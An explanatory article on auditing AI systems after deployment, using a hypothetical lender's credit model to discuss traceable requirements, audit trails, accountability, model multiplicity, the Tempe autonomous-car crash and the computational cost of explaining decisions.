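# Auditability and accountability of AI systems: traceable requirements and checks after deployment

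## What it takes to check an AI system after it is in use

Auditability and accountability concern what people can find out about an AI system in use and who must answer for what they find. Both ideas predate computing and have roots in keeping and inspecting accounts. For AI, the work starts before release, when an organisation writes down what its system must do, and continues for as long as someone may question the system's outputs.

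A hypothetical refused loan shows most of the difficulties. A lender receives 40,000 applications a month. A credit model estimates how likely each applicant is to default, and the lender refuses those whose estimate is above a cut-off. In March 2024 it refuses a woman with a steady income, and in March 2026 she complains to an ombudsman about it. By then the lender has handled about 960,000 more applications and replaced the model, and the analyst who chose the cut-off has left. The ombudsman's investigator has to establish what the lender had promised, what happened to this application, and who decided it should be handled that way.

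### What was promised

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or be, under stated conditions. Verification means using evidence to check whether the system meets a requirement. Post-deployment verification is the same check done once the system is in use, by examining its records, its outputs or the model itself. "We lend fairly and explain our decisions" is not a requirement in this sense, because nothing the investigator might discover about March 2024 would contradict it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. It does not ask for certainty, which it leaves to mathematical proof.

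The invented lender has written down three requirements:

- **R1 (transparency):** for any refusal in the past five years, the lender can state the smallest change in the recorded inputs that would have led to approval.
- **R2a (resilience):** when the credit-bureau feed fails, the system refuses no application automatically.
- **R2b (resilience):** defaults among approved loans stay below 4% when the mix of applicants shifts.

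A system is transparent if those entitled to know how it works and why it does what it does can find out. It is resilient if it keeps working, or fails safely and recovers, when conditions change or something goes wrong. Robustness is the part of resilience that involves behaving acceptably under stated changes to inputs or operating conditions. R2b is therefore a robustness requirement, while R2a is about failing safely.

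R1 is the requirement that matters to the applicant. If the lender can tell her that it would have approved the loan had her card debt been €900 lower, she can check the debt on record and object if it was never hers. R1 is also demanding, because 40,000 applications a month add up to 2.4 million over five years, and the lender may later have to explain any refusal among them.

A lender can keep all three promises and still lend badly, for example by turning away whole districts to hold defaults under 4%. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones. Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation. An investigator who finds R2b satisfied cannot tell from that result whether 4% was a sensible figure.

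### What happened

An audit is a systematic, documented process of gathering evidence and judging it against stated criteria. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on AI system logging, uses a similar definition but adds that the process must be independent, though a note allows internal audits, which an organisation runs on itself. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that the standard had only reached the final-draft stage, so the published wording may differ from the 2025 text.

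That text defines auditability as the "capability of collecting and making available necessary evidential information" about an AI system's operation and use, for the purpose of an audit. This requires both collecting the information and being able to provide it. If a lender has stored every application since 2019 but cannot retrieve the one from March 2024 that an investigator needs, its records don't help the investigator.

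*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, with which it is often confused. Explainability is about making a system's processes understandable to humans. According to the paper, outsiders can evaluate an auditable system against set standards whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. For example, an auditor with reliable lists of feed outages and automatic refusals can check R2a without knowing how the model arrives at its estimates. The distinction does not hold for R1, where the explanation is itself what was promised.

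Such evidence usually takes the form of an audit trail, a chronological record of events and decisions, protected so that later changes to it can be detected. It consists of log entries, each recording one event, state, input, output or decision. Kroll asks that the records be faithful to what the system did, that they stay intact from creation to review, and that both facts be evident to the overseer and to anyone who relies on the overseer's judgement. The last condition is the hardest for a lender to meet, because its own assurance that the March 2024 entry is genuine is weak evidence in a dispute to which it is a party.

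ISO/IEC's definition of auditability also has a gap, because it covers only evidence about "operation and use". A perfect log of this evidence might show that the model estimated the applicant's risk of default at 31%, that the cut-off was 25%, and that the application was refused as a result. It would not show why the cut-off was set at 25%, which past loans were chosen to train the model, or who approved either choice.

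### Who decided

Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from an outcome back to the design choices, data, purposes and people behind it, and forward again. A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Software engineers had the idea long before anyone applied it to AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software life-cycle standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships among items such as requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks.

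In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll made the idea a principle for governing computing systems. The principle requires establishing how a system worked, as well as how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. For the refused applicant, the trail would run from the refusal to the version of the model in use that day, to the cut-off, to the memorandum proposing 25%, and to the manager who signed it. The same links, followed forward from the memorandum, lead to everyone else the cut-off affected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that a traceable outcome must lead back to the responsible parties, among other things.

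Accountability requires more than tracing a decision to a named party. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government rather than AI, lists seven elements: (1) there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. Here the lender is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. Bovens wrote "consequences" rather than "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress.

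Under this definition, accountability requires more than transparency or records. If the lender published its full model on its website, it would be transparent, which Bovens regards as an important precondition for accountability. But publication would not oblige anyone in particular to examine the model, or give the applicant anyone who could question the lender and expect a reply. Kroll similarly notes that records do little for accountability if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them.

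The model cannot be the actor either. Kroll argues that records may be kept about software, but whoever answers for it must be a person or an organisation able to bear responsibility. The candidates are often the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If the invented lender had bought its model, each firm might say the other was responsible.

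The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Kroll recounts, shows that an inquiry can establish what went wrong without settling who was responsible. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine failed because a number was too large for the format the software tried to convert it to. The backup and active copies ran the same computation, so both crashed, and bad data then steered the rocket off course until it destroyed itself. The subroutine was needed only to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, but it was left running in case of a brief launch delay. Direct losses came to about $370 million. The inquiry reconstructed the technical failure in detail, yet no individual or team was held directly responsible, because programmers, designers, test engineers and managers had each attended to their own part. Kroll does not consider this a plain failure of accountability, because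 the European Space Agency did answer for the loss and engineering practice changed. Something similar could happen at a lender whose data team, risk team and software supplier each did a reasonable job, though with less at stake and probably no formal inquiry.

### Learning algorithm, model and system

Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because "the AI" can mean several things. The learning algorithm is the procedure that produces a model from data, and the deployed system runs that model. (The ISO/IEC draft uses "model" more broadly, for any logical representation of a system, a process or data.) At the lender, the learning algorithm ran once, during development, on past loans and their outcomes, and the system now applies the resulting model to every new applicant. The rest of the system consists of the credit-bureau feed, the cut-off, the rule for missing data, the staff who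 can override a refusal, and the letter that goes out.

The lender's requirement R2a applies entirely to the system. A model that receives a blank in place of the bureau data will generally return either a number or an error, and the software around it determines whether a refusal follows. R1 requires the model, the cut-off and the recorded inputs together, and the choice of learning algorithm affects how hard it is to meet. R2b depends on the model, the cut-off and who applies, which the lender does not fully control.

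Kroll uses credit scoring to make a related point about scale. One can ask whether the score reflects a borrower's risk, whether it works when loan officers use it and applicants try to game it, or whether it damages credit markets and discriminates against already disadvantaged groups. Evidence on the first question does not settle the others, so a firm does not answer a complaint about its lending by citing its model's accuracy.

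### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Engineers prefer to verify a system before it is used. They fix a rule, turn it into requirements, build to those requirements and check the result, so that they don't discover weaknesses when people already depend on the system. Verma and colleagues warn that when an external audit comes only after deployment, remedies may arrive late and harm may spread in the meantime. The lender should test before release, but its three requirements would still be unresolved afterwards, for different reasons.

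In an example for R2b (the figures are again invented), approved salaried borrowers default at a rate of 2% and approved self-employed borrowers at 8%. If one approved borrower in five is self-employed, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%, which is within R2b's limit. Then a large local employer closes, many of its former staff start businesses, and the self-employed share rises to two in five. The rate becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.4%, having reached the 4% limit when the self-employed share was one third. The model still judges each applicant exactly as it did in the tests. The lender could have tested such a mix before release, but the test could not have shown that the mix would occur, or that the two default rates would hold when it did. And since loans take months or years to go bad, the evidence on R2b comes in long after the approvals.

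R1 is hard to check once the lender has replaced the model. A test result applies only to the version tested, and the lender no longer runs the model that refused the applicant in March 2024. If the lender retrained every quarter, five years of refusals would involve 20 models, and an excellent result for the newest would not show how well the one that refused this applicant worked.

R2a concerns an event that may not occur until the system is in use. The lender can rehearse an outage by disconnecting the feed, but a real failure may look different. The bureau might keep sending data that is three weeks old, or send zeros where it should send nothing, and the system might not recognise either as a failure. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the introduction to their draft that developers and stakeholders "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". According to the same draft,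 logs can be used to assess whether a system still meets its requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and security.

Early tests have a further weakness, which comes from the way learning algorithms work. Kroll points out that a rule learned from data escapes even the basic scrutiny that a hand-written rule gets when other people read it and object. Kroll's example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others, though doctors knew the opposite to be true. The hospital routinely sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the model's ratings reflected the effect of the treatment rather than the danger of the disease. Test data from the same hospital would have made the mistake look correct. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it could have denied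 asthmatic patients the treatment that had kept them safe.

### Early statements of the problem

Teams have been advised to plan for later checks since at least 2019, when Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya set out eleven practices for decision makers at the US Department of Defense in *AI Engineering*. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. One practice was to choose algorithms for what the model has to do rather than for their popularity, because algorithms differ in how interpretable their models are and how well they withstand manipulation. Another was to define checkpoints with recovery, traceability and the justification of decisions in mind. If models change periodically, they thought it might be enough to record the dates when each version was in use. If models change frequently or continually, a team has to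 work out how to link each input to the model that evaluated it, and how to keep that information. For the invented lender, the first approach means keeping a short table of dates, while the second means adding a field to each of 2.4 million records.

A year later, Brundage and colleagues wrote more bluntly that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps taken in problem definition, design, development and operation, which left nobody accountable for later claims about those systems. They compared AI with commercial aircraft, which carry flight data recorders, and with industries such as nuclear power, which work under a functional safety standard, IEC 61508. When discussing models that are hard to interpret, they cited a New York investigation, then still open, into apparent gender discrimination in Apple Card credit limits. They recommended that standards bodies work with academia and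 industry to develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI, and that any resulting standards be free to read. The logging draft meets part of the first recommendation, but readers have to buy it.

Practice has changed more slowly than the standards. Verma and colleagues (2025) still listed incomplete documentation and a lack of effective system logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Developers, often working on several projects at once, tended to see documentation as time-consuming and optional.

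## Writing requirements that can be checked later

Teams that build AI systems find it hard to write requirements for them. In *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) reviewed 126 studies published up to July 2023 and found that specifying requirements was among the most common difficulties. This is partly because learning algorithms work from examples. Developers of conventional software state what the program must do and translate that into code, but a team can finish a model without anyone having written down what it should do in a particular case.

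### The parts of a checkable requirement

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system, model or component will maintain acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. The paper's example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the test images carry a stated level of random noise. Passing this test does not show that the classifier can handle fog or blur, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to others.

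Their definition covers the object assessed, the expected behaviour, the conditions and the threshold. For a check made years later, the requirement must also state which population of cases the claim covers, what evidence to keep and who does the checking. The hypothetical lender can use all seven parts to fix its early drafts.

R1 began as "our credit model is transparent". It has to cover the whole system, not just the model, in the version that ran on the day of the refusal. Otherwise the lender could satisfy R1 with its current model, which did not process the application.

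The expected behaviour, stating the smallest change that would have led to approval, is much clearer than "transparent", but "smallest" is still ambiguous. The requirement gives no way to decide whether €900 less card debt is a smaller change than €150 more monthly income, and the two affect a household differently. The lender can avoid this comparison by treating card debt, monthly income and the amount requested separately. For each, it states the smallest change in that input alone that would have led to approval, or states that no such change exists.

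R1 applies only to automatic refusals. If an employee overrode an approval, no change to the inputs would have helped the applicant, so the lender needs a separate requirement for overrides. The lender also needs a way to test whether an answer given under R1 is right. The checker can enter the application again with the stated change, using the version of the system that refused the original, and see whether the system approves it. If the system also approves the application with a change €50 smaller, the stated change was not the smallest.

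R2b began as "our lending stays resilient when conditions change". If it were rewritten as "defaults stay below 4%", a lender could pass by approving more loans. Suppose 45 of 1,000 loans approved in January default by the end of December, a rate of 4.5%. If the lender approves another 1,000 loans in December and counts all 2,000 together, the rate drops to 2.25%, because the new borrowers have had no time to default. So the requirement has to include a definition of default and a fixed period for tracking each month's loans.

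The conditions also need a range. In the earlier example, defaults reached the 4% limit once a third of approved borrowers were self-employed, so the lender could reasonably promise to stay below that limit as long as the self-employed share is no more than 30%. That promise alone would leave the lender with no obligation above 30%, so a further clause requires a review of the cut-off whenever the share exceeds that level.

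| Part | R1 (transparency) | R2b (resilience) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system version that made the decision | The system that approves loans, including its cut-off |
| Behaviour | States, for each of three inputs, the smallest change that would have led to approval, or that none exists | Keeps defaults low; a default is a payment 90 days late |
| Conditions | Also after the lender has replaced the model | Self-employed share of approvals up to 30%; above that, a review within a month |
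| Threshold | An answer in ten working days, correct to within €50 | Below 4% within 12 months of approval |
| Population | Every automatic refusal of the past five years | All loans approved in a given month |
| Evidence | Inputs, version, cut-off, and a copy of the version that still runs | Approval dates, employment types, repayments |
| Checker | An internal auditor, who picks the refusals | A risk officer with no approval targets |

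It matters who does the checking. If the lending team picked the refusals for the R1 check, it could choose ones it knew it could explain.

### What practitioners made of such requirements

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the literature to determine what any framework for auditing robustness should require. They derived 43 requirements from the 74 records they retained out of 2,890. In the summer of 2026, they asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

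One of the 43 requirements, on claims, is that an audit should state the system boundary, the disturbances and failures it considers, its assumptions, and what it leaves out, with reasons; 81.25% of respondents agreed. On evidence, 84.38% agreed that logs should allow an auditor to diagnose a failure, and 86.72% that a report should document risks, evidence and conclusions. 83.59% agreed that a system should be reassessed at intervals or after important changes. Some respondents added that repeating an audit after every minor change would be excessive, so Owotogbe and colleagues tie reassessment to changes that could materially affect the claim. At the lender, moving the cut-off from 25% to 27% would call for reassessment, but rewording the refusal letter would not.

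Two respondents also pointed out that the list omitted the risks of components supplied by another organisation. This became a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. It requires auditors to identify such components and say how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. The lender probably cannot inspect the internal checks of the credit bureau it depends on, so it would have to say so in any audit of R2a.

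The survey measured whether people found the requirements relevant and practicable. Nobody has yet tried them in real robustness audits to see whether they help. The ratings also don't distinguish essential requirements from merely sensible ones very well, since agreement ranged only from about 72% to 88%, and it is easy to agree that someone should keep logs. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced: 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The list is a reasonable way to avoid forgetting something, but the survey is weak evidence that audits which follow it would find more faults.

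### Properties nobody specified

An accurate model may still lack other properties that a lender wants but has not specified. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the same source as the training data. The process then provides no basis for choosing among these models, even if they behave very differently elsewhere.

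To show this, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the standard test did little to predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

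D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in medical imaging when they trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random start. The models differed more on images taken with a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Among ten models that classified skin conditions, accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than overall, though the researchers treated that evidence as exploratory. They proposed stating the expected behaviour explicitly and checking it with a stress test, which uses inputs designed to show whether the model behaves as stated. For R2b, the lender could train several models on the same past loans and compare their errors on self-employed applicants before choosing one.

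Later studies have measured how often equally good models give different predictions for the same person, and the rate depends heavily on the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models. Their main experiments compared sets of 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. With two exceptions, the models in a set could not be distinguished by accuracy. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound classifiers. Larger models differed less in their predictions when they were also more accurate, but otherwise size had little effect.

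Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement between models than earlier work might suggest. They studied a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help judge whether inmates will reoffend, and built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, even though the models weighted the inputs quite differently. Disagreements clustered near the decision boundary. Singh and Castillo also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a risk score and that error rates be similar across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have contributed to the agreement. If they are right, specifying more of what a model must do also makes its predictions less arbitrary. But they did not isolate that effect, and the same pattern might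 not hold for loans.

For an individual applicant, an average like 91% is little comfort. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the case of a model that denies a loan which an equally accurate one would approve, and notes that the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a number for this, the conflict ratio. It is the share of comparably accurate models that side with the minority on a given person:

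conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

If 150 of 200 models refuse an applicant and 50 approve, the ratio is 50/200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, an even split. Frohnapfel and colleagues connect the measure to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. They see this as a reason to give deployers a way to calculate the ratio for each person, though they acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers. The lender could then add a requirement that staff review any refusal with a ratio above, say, 0.2.

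Such a review would still miss some mistakes. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out that models can agree and all be wrong. They tested a rule that sends inconsistent cases to a human expert. Using a group of models rather than one substantially reduced the number of errors that escaped review, but moderately increased the number of cases sent to experts.

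Equally accurate models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a comparison of two credit-scoring models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of multiplicity. It cautions that differences between two models' post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards, do not prove that the models work differently inside. Either credit model could satisfy R1, provided the lender reported the changes correctly. If the lender wants to rule out the model influenced by gender, it needs another requirement, for instance that changing an applicant's recorded gender alone never changes the decision.

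### The Tempe crash

A missing provision in the design of an Uber test car contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. The car struck her at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

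The recorded data let investigators trace what the software had perceived. According to the report to the board, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its classification of her kept changing, and according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, each change reset the tracking, so the system did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary object, then reclassified the object as a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 21 metres in 1.2.

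These records establish what happened but do not by themselves explain why so much warning was of no use. The system's design was part of the reason. Smart Cities Dive reports the finding that, because Herzberg was not at a crosswalk, the system did not predict that she would cross. KPBS (2019) reported that the braking system was also not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber's developers had disabled the emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the human operator had to handle emergencies. The car alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact.

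If Uber had required the car to detect obstacles at least five seconds ahead, the car would have met that requirement on the night of the crash. A useful requirement would have covered people anywhere on the road, including away from crossings, and set a time by which the car had to start braking. To specify the conditions and the population, someone would have had to ask where pedestrians walk. They could still have answered badly, and a team can overlook a case when writing requirements as easily as when writing software.

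The design was only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video, that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Because Uber relied on the operator, her attention was in effect a safety requirement, and it needed a threshold and a checker as much as the software did. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the missing behaviour was technically achievable.

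### Behaviour documents for language models

Developers of language models publish long documents about how their models should behave, which can serve as loose requirements. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks whose instructions take priority and illustrates many of its rules with examples of better and worse replies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining reasons, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

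Both documents name the object and describe the behaviour, often with conditions. Most of their statements don't specify a threshold, a population of conversations or an outside checker. For example, the Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy before OpenAI had a release test for it.

Researchers who test models against such documents therefore have to supply the missing parts. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues extracted more than 100 statements from developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. They looked especially at whether a developer's model follows the developer's document when the judge is also that developer's model. A developer whose model fails this test has little reason to claim the judge was biased against it, but a pass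 is weaker evidence because the model and the judge may misread the document in the same way.

A checker cannot mark a reply as a breach if the document supports both that reply and its opposite. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. It found more than 70,000 cases of marked disagreement among the models, and traced some of them to principles that contradict each other or allow several readings.

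### Values without a number

One objection to checkable requirements is that some values lose their meaning when they are given a threshold. Frohnapfel and colleagues describe this problem for European standards, which sort systems into compliant and non-compliant, whereas protecting fundamental rights usually requires weighing interests in context. A lender that promised to treat applicants with respect could count complaints and measure the reading level of its letters, but both figures might improve while the letters stayed insulting.

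A requirement that can't be expressed as a number can still be checked later if it specifies who will judge and how. For example, a lender could have two complaint handlers from outside the lending team read 50 randomly chosen refusal letters each quarter and judge them against a written guide with examples. Each would record a verdict and their reasons, and a third would settle any disagreement. An investigator could later establish whether the readings took place, reread the letters and dispute a verdict.

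Singh and Castillo used a similar procedure to decide who counted as having reoffended. The legal rules are complicated, partly because a person may return to prison for a crime that predates the first sentence. Researchers at Catalonia's justice department checked random samples of labels from a rule-based program and gave reasons wherever they thought a label was wrong. Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the program and the researchers fully agreed. Respect is harder to judge because no statute defines it, and two careful readers may never fully agree. The lender should therefore keep the disagreements on file too, so that an investigator can see which verdicts were close.

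Judging can also become a formality. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues warned of "rubber-stamping" in human oversight. The lender could check whether its readers were still paying attention by mixing a few deliberately bad letters into each quarter's sample.

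## How the choice of learning algorithm limits later explanation

After writing R1, the invented lender still has to train a model whose refusals it can explain. How hard that is depends on the kind of model and on what the applicant asks. Under R1, she learns what change would have led to approval. She might also ask which facts about her were enough to rule out a loan, or how applicants who share some of those facts usually fare. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines such questions precisely and works out how much computation an exact answer takes for three kinds of model.

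Their models take only yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output. For a model M and an applicant's inputs x, the definitions are:

- The minimum change required is the smallest number of inputs one must flip to get some y with M(y) ≠ M(x).
- A minimum sufficient reason is the smallest set of inputs that, held at their values in x, guarantees the outcome M(x) whatever values the other inputs take.
- A count of completions fixes some inputs and counts the combinations of the others that lead to a given outcome.

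### One refusal worked by hand

Suppose the lender used a much simpler model than its real one, which adds up points for five yes/no inputs and approves any application with at least 8. (The points are invented too.)

| Input | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 5 | Yes |
| No late payments in two years | 3 | No |
| Card debt below €2,000 | 2 | No |
| Account open for three years | 1 | Yes |
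| Same address for three years | 1 | No |

The applicant scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the lender refuses her. A clean payment record would have raised her score to 9 and a low card debt to exactly 8, but a longer stay at her address would have raised it only to 7. The minimum change is therefore one input, which could be either her payment record or her card debt, and the definition doesn't favour one over the other. A late payment stays on her record for two years, but she might pay down the card in a few months, so the lender should tell her about both.

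The same method works for any linear model, meaning one that adds up weighted inputs. It ranks the inputs by how far flipping each would move the score toward the threshold, then flips them in order, starting with the largest effect, until the score crosses it. Even with 200 inputs, this only requires sorting a list.

To find a minimum sufficient reason for the refusal, one starts from the maximum score of 12. The late payments reduce it to 9, which would still pass, and the high card debt reduces it to 7, which fails. Together, these two facts guarantee a refusal whatever the applicant's income, account and address are, but no single fact about her would guarantee it.

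The count holds her steady income and three-year account fixed, which leaves eight combinations of the other three inputs. The lender refuses in two of them, when all three answers are no and when only the address counts in her favour. Barceló and colleagues note that such a share can be read as a probability if the remaining inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Borrowers' data rarely meet these conditions, since people with late payments also tend to have more card debt.

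Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 60 free inputs have more than a billion billion combinations. Barceló and colleagues proved that exact counting for linear models in general belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. But if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are here, one can go through the inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations produce each total.

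### The same rule as a tree

A decision tree asks one question at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. This tree makes exactly the same decisions as the points:

| Leaf | Decision | Answers she would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income | Refuse | |
| Steady income, no late payments | Approve | 1 |
| Steady income, late payments, high card debt | Refuse (her leaf) | |
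| Steady income, late payments, low card debt, older account | Approve | 1 |
| Steady income, late payments, low card debt, newer account, older address | Approve | 3 |
| Steady income, late payments, low card debt, newer account, newer address | Refuse | |

To find the minimum change, one goes through each leaf that ends in approval, counts how many of her answers would have to change to reach it, and takes the lowest count. The computation grows only with the size of the tree.

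Sufficient reasons are harder to get from a tree. A loan officer who read out the path to the applicant's leaf would tell her that the lender refused her because of a steady income, late payments and high card debt. Her income didn't matter, because late payments and high card debt lead to a refusal either way. In a small tree, the officer can see this by checking that no approving leaf is compatible with those two facts. In a large tree, the officer can still drop facts one by one until all those left are needed to guarantee the refusal. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, confirm that a reason of this kind is quick to find for a single tree. It may not be the shortest reason, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest one in every tree.

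### Where exact answers become expensive

The "trees" in Barceló and colleagues' results are free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees but also allow branches to merge, provided no path tests the same input twice.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
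| Does a given set of inputs suffice? | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Count of completions | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Efficient" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which one can check a proposed "yes" quickly, even if finding it is slow. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. coNP is the class of yes/no problems for which one can check a "no" quickly, using a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably stay hard even for someone who can solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the counting version of NP.

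The gaps in the table rest on the usual but unproven assumption that no fast methods exist for NP-complete problems. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP problem, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described as unsolved on 28 November. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in mathematics on the same day.

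Exact explanations of neural networks are hard to compute because the networks can imitate any logical circuit. A common building block of a network computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For inputs of 0 or 1, it works as a NOT gate with z = 1 − x and as an AND gate with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Such parts can form a network whose output depends on solving a puzzle. Barceló and colleagues used the vertex cover problem, which is to place as few guards as possible at road junctions so that every road has a guard at one end or both. A fast exact method for finding the smallest input change that alters any network's output would also solve that problem. They also gave theoretical evidence that depth adds to the difficulty, since under a further assumption, and for networks with limited precision, finding this change is harder with 36 layers than with six.

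An auditor can confirm that a stated change would have led to approval by running the model once, but showing that no smaller change would have worked is harder.

No model in the table is best for every question. A lender that promised only the minimum change could use a tree or a linear model. A linear model would be better if the lender promised the shortest sufficient reason, and a tree would be better if it promised exact counts.

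### Readable parts, unreadable wholes

Many credit models are ensembles, which combine the votes or scores of many small models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding the minimum change that would alter a decision is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees, even if every tree is tiny. In a single tree, one can examine each leaf separately, but an ensemble's decision depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in each tree. Three trees with 30 leaves each have up to 27,000 combinations of leaves, which a computer can easily check. A hundred such trees have up to 30¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 148 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones when explanations matter.

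Combining linear models causes even more difficulty, because just two are enough to make the minimum change hard to find. If one model requires a total of at least 100 and the other a total of at most 100, the pair approves only when the total is exactly 100. The proof relies on a classic hard problem, choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target.

Rules written in plain language can also be hard to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules with a default for cases that no rule covers. Each rule may be short, but even finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous facts is hard for a decision set, though easy for a tree. When someone drops a fact, several rules may together cover every remaining case, which a reader can't see from any single rule.

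Additive models add up a separate curve for each input. According to *Additive Models Explained* (2025), most kinds of explanation are far easier to compute for these models when each input has few enough possible values to list than when it can vary more freely. A lender that sorted incomes into ten bands might therefore find explanations easier to compute than one that used exact amounts, but it would lose some information about its applicants.

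### Ordinary cases

A proof of NP-hardness shows that, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no method is both exact and fast on every possible model, but the lender's own model may not be among the hard ones. Lenders don't train credit models to solve problems like placing guards at junctions, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case. Bassan and colleagues cite several projects that compute exact explanations for tree ensembles with general-purpose solvers, which often work well on problems that are hard in theory.

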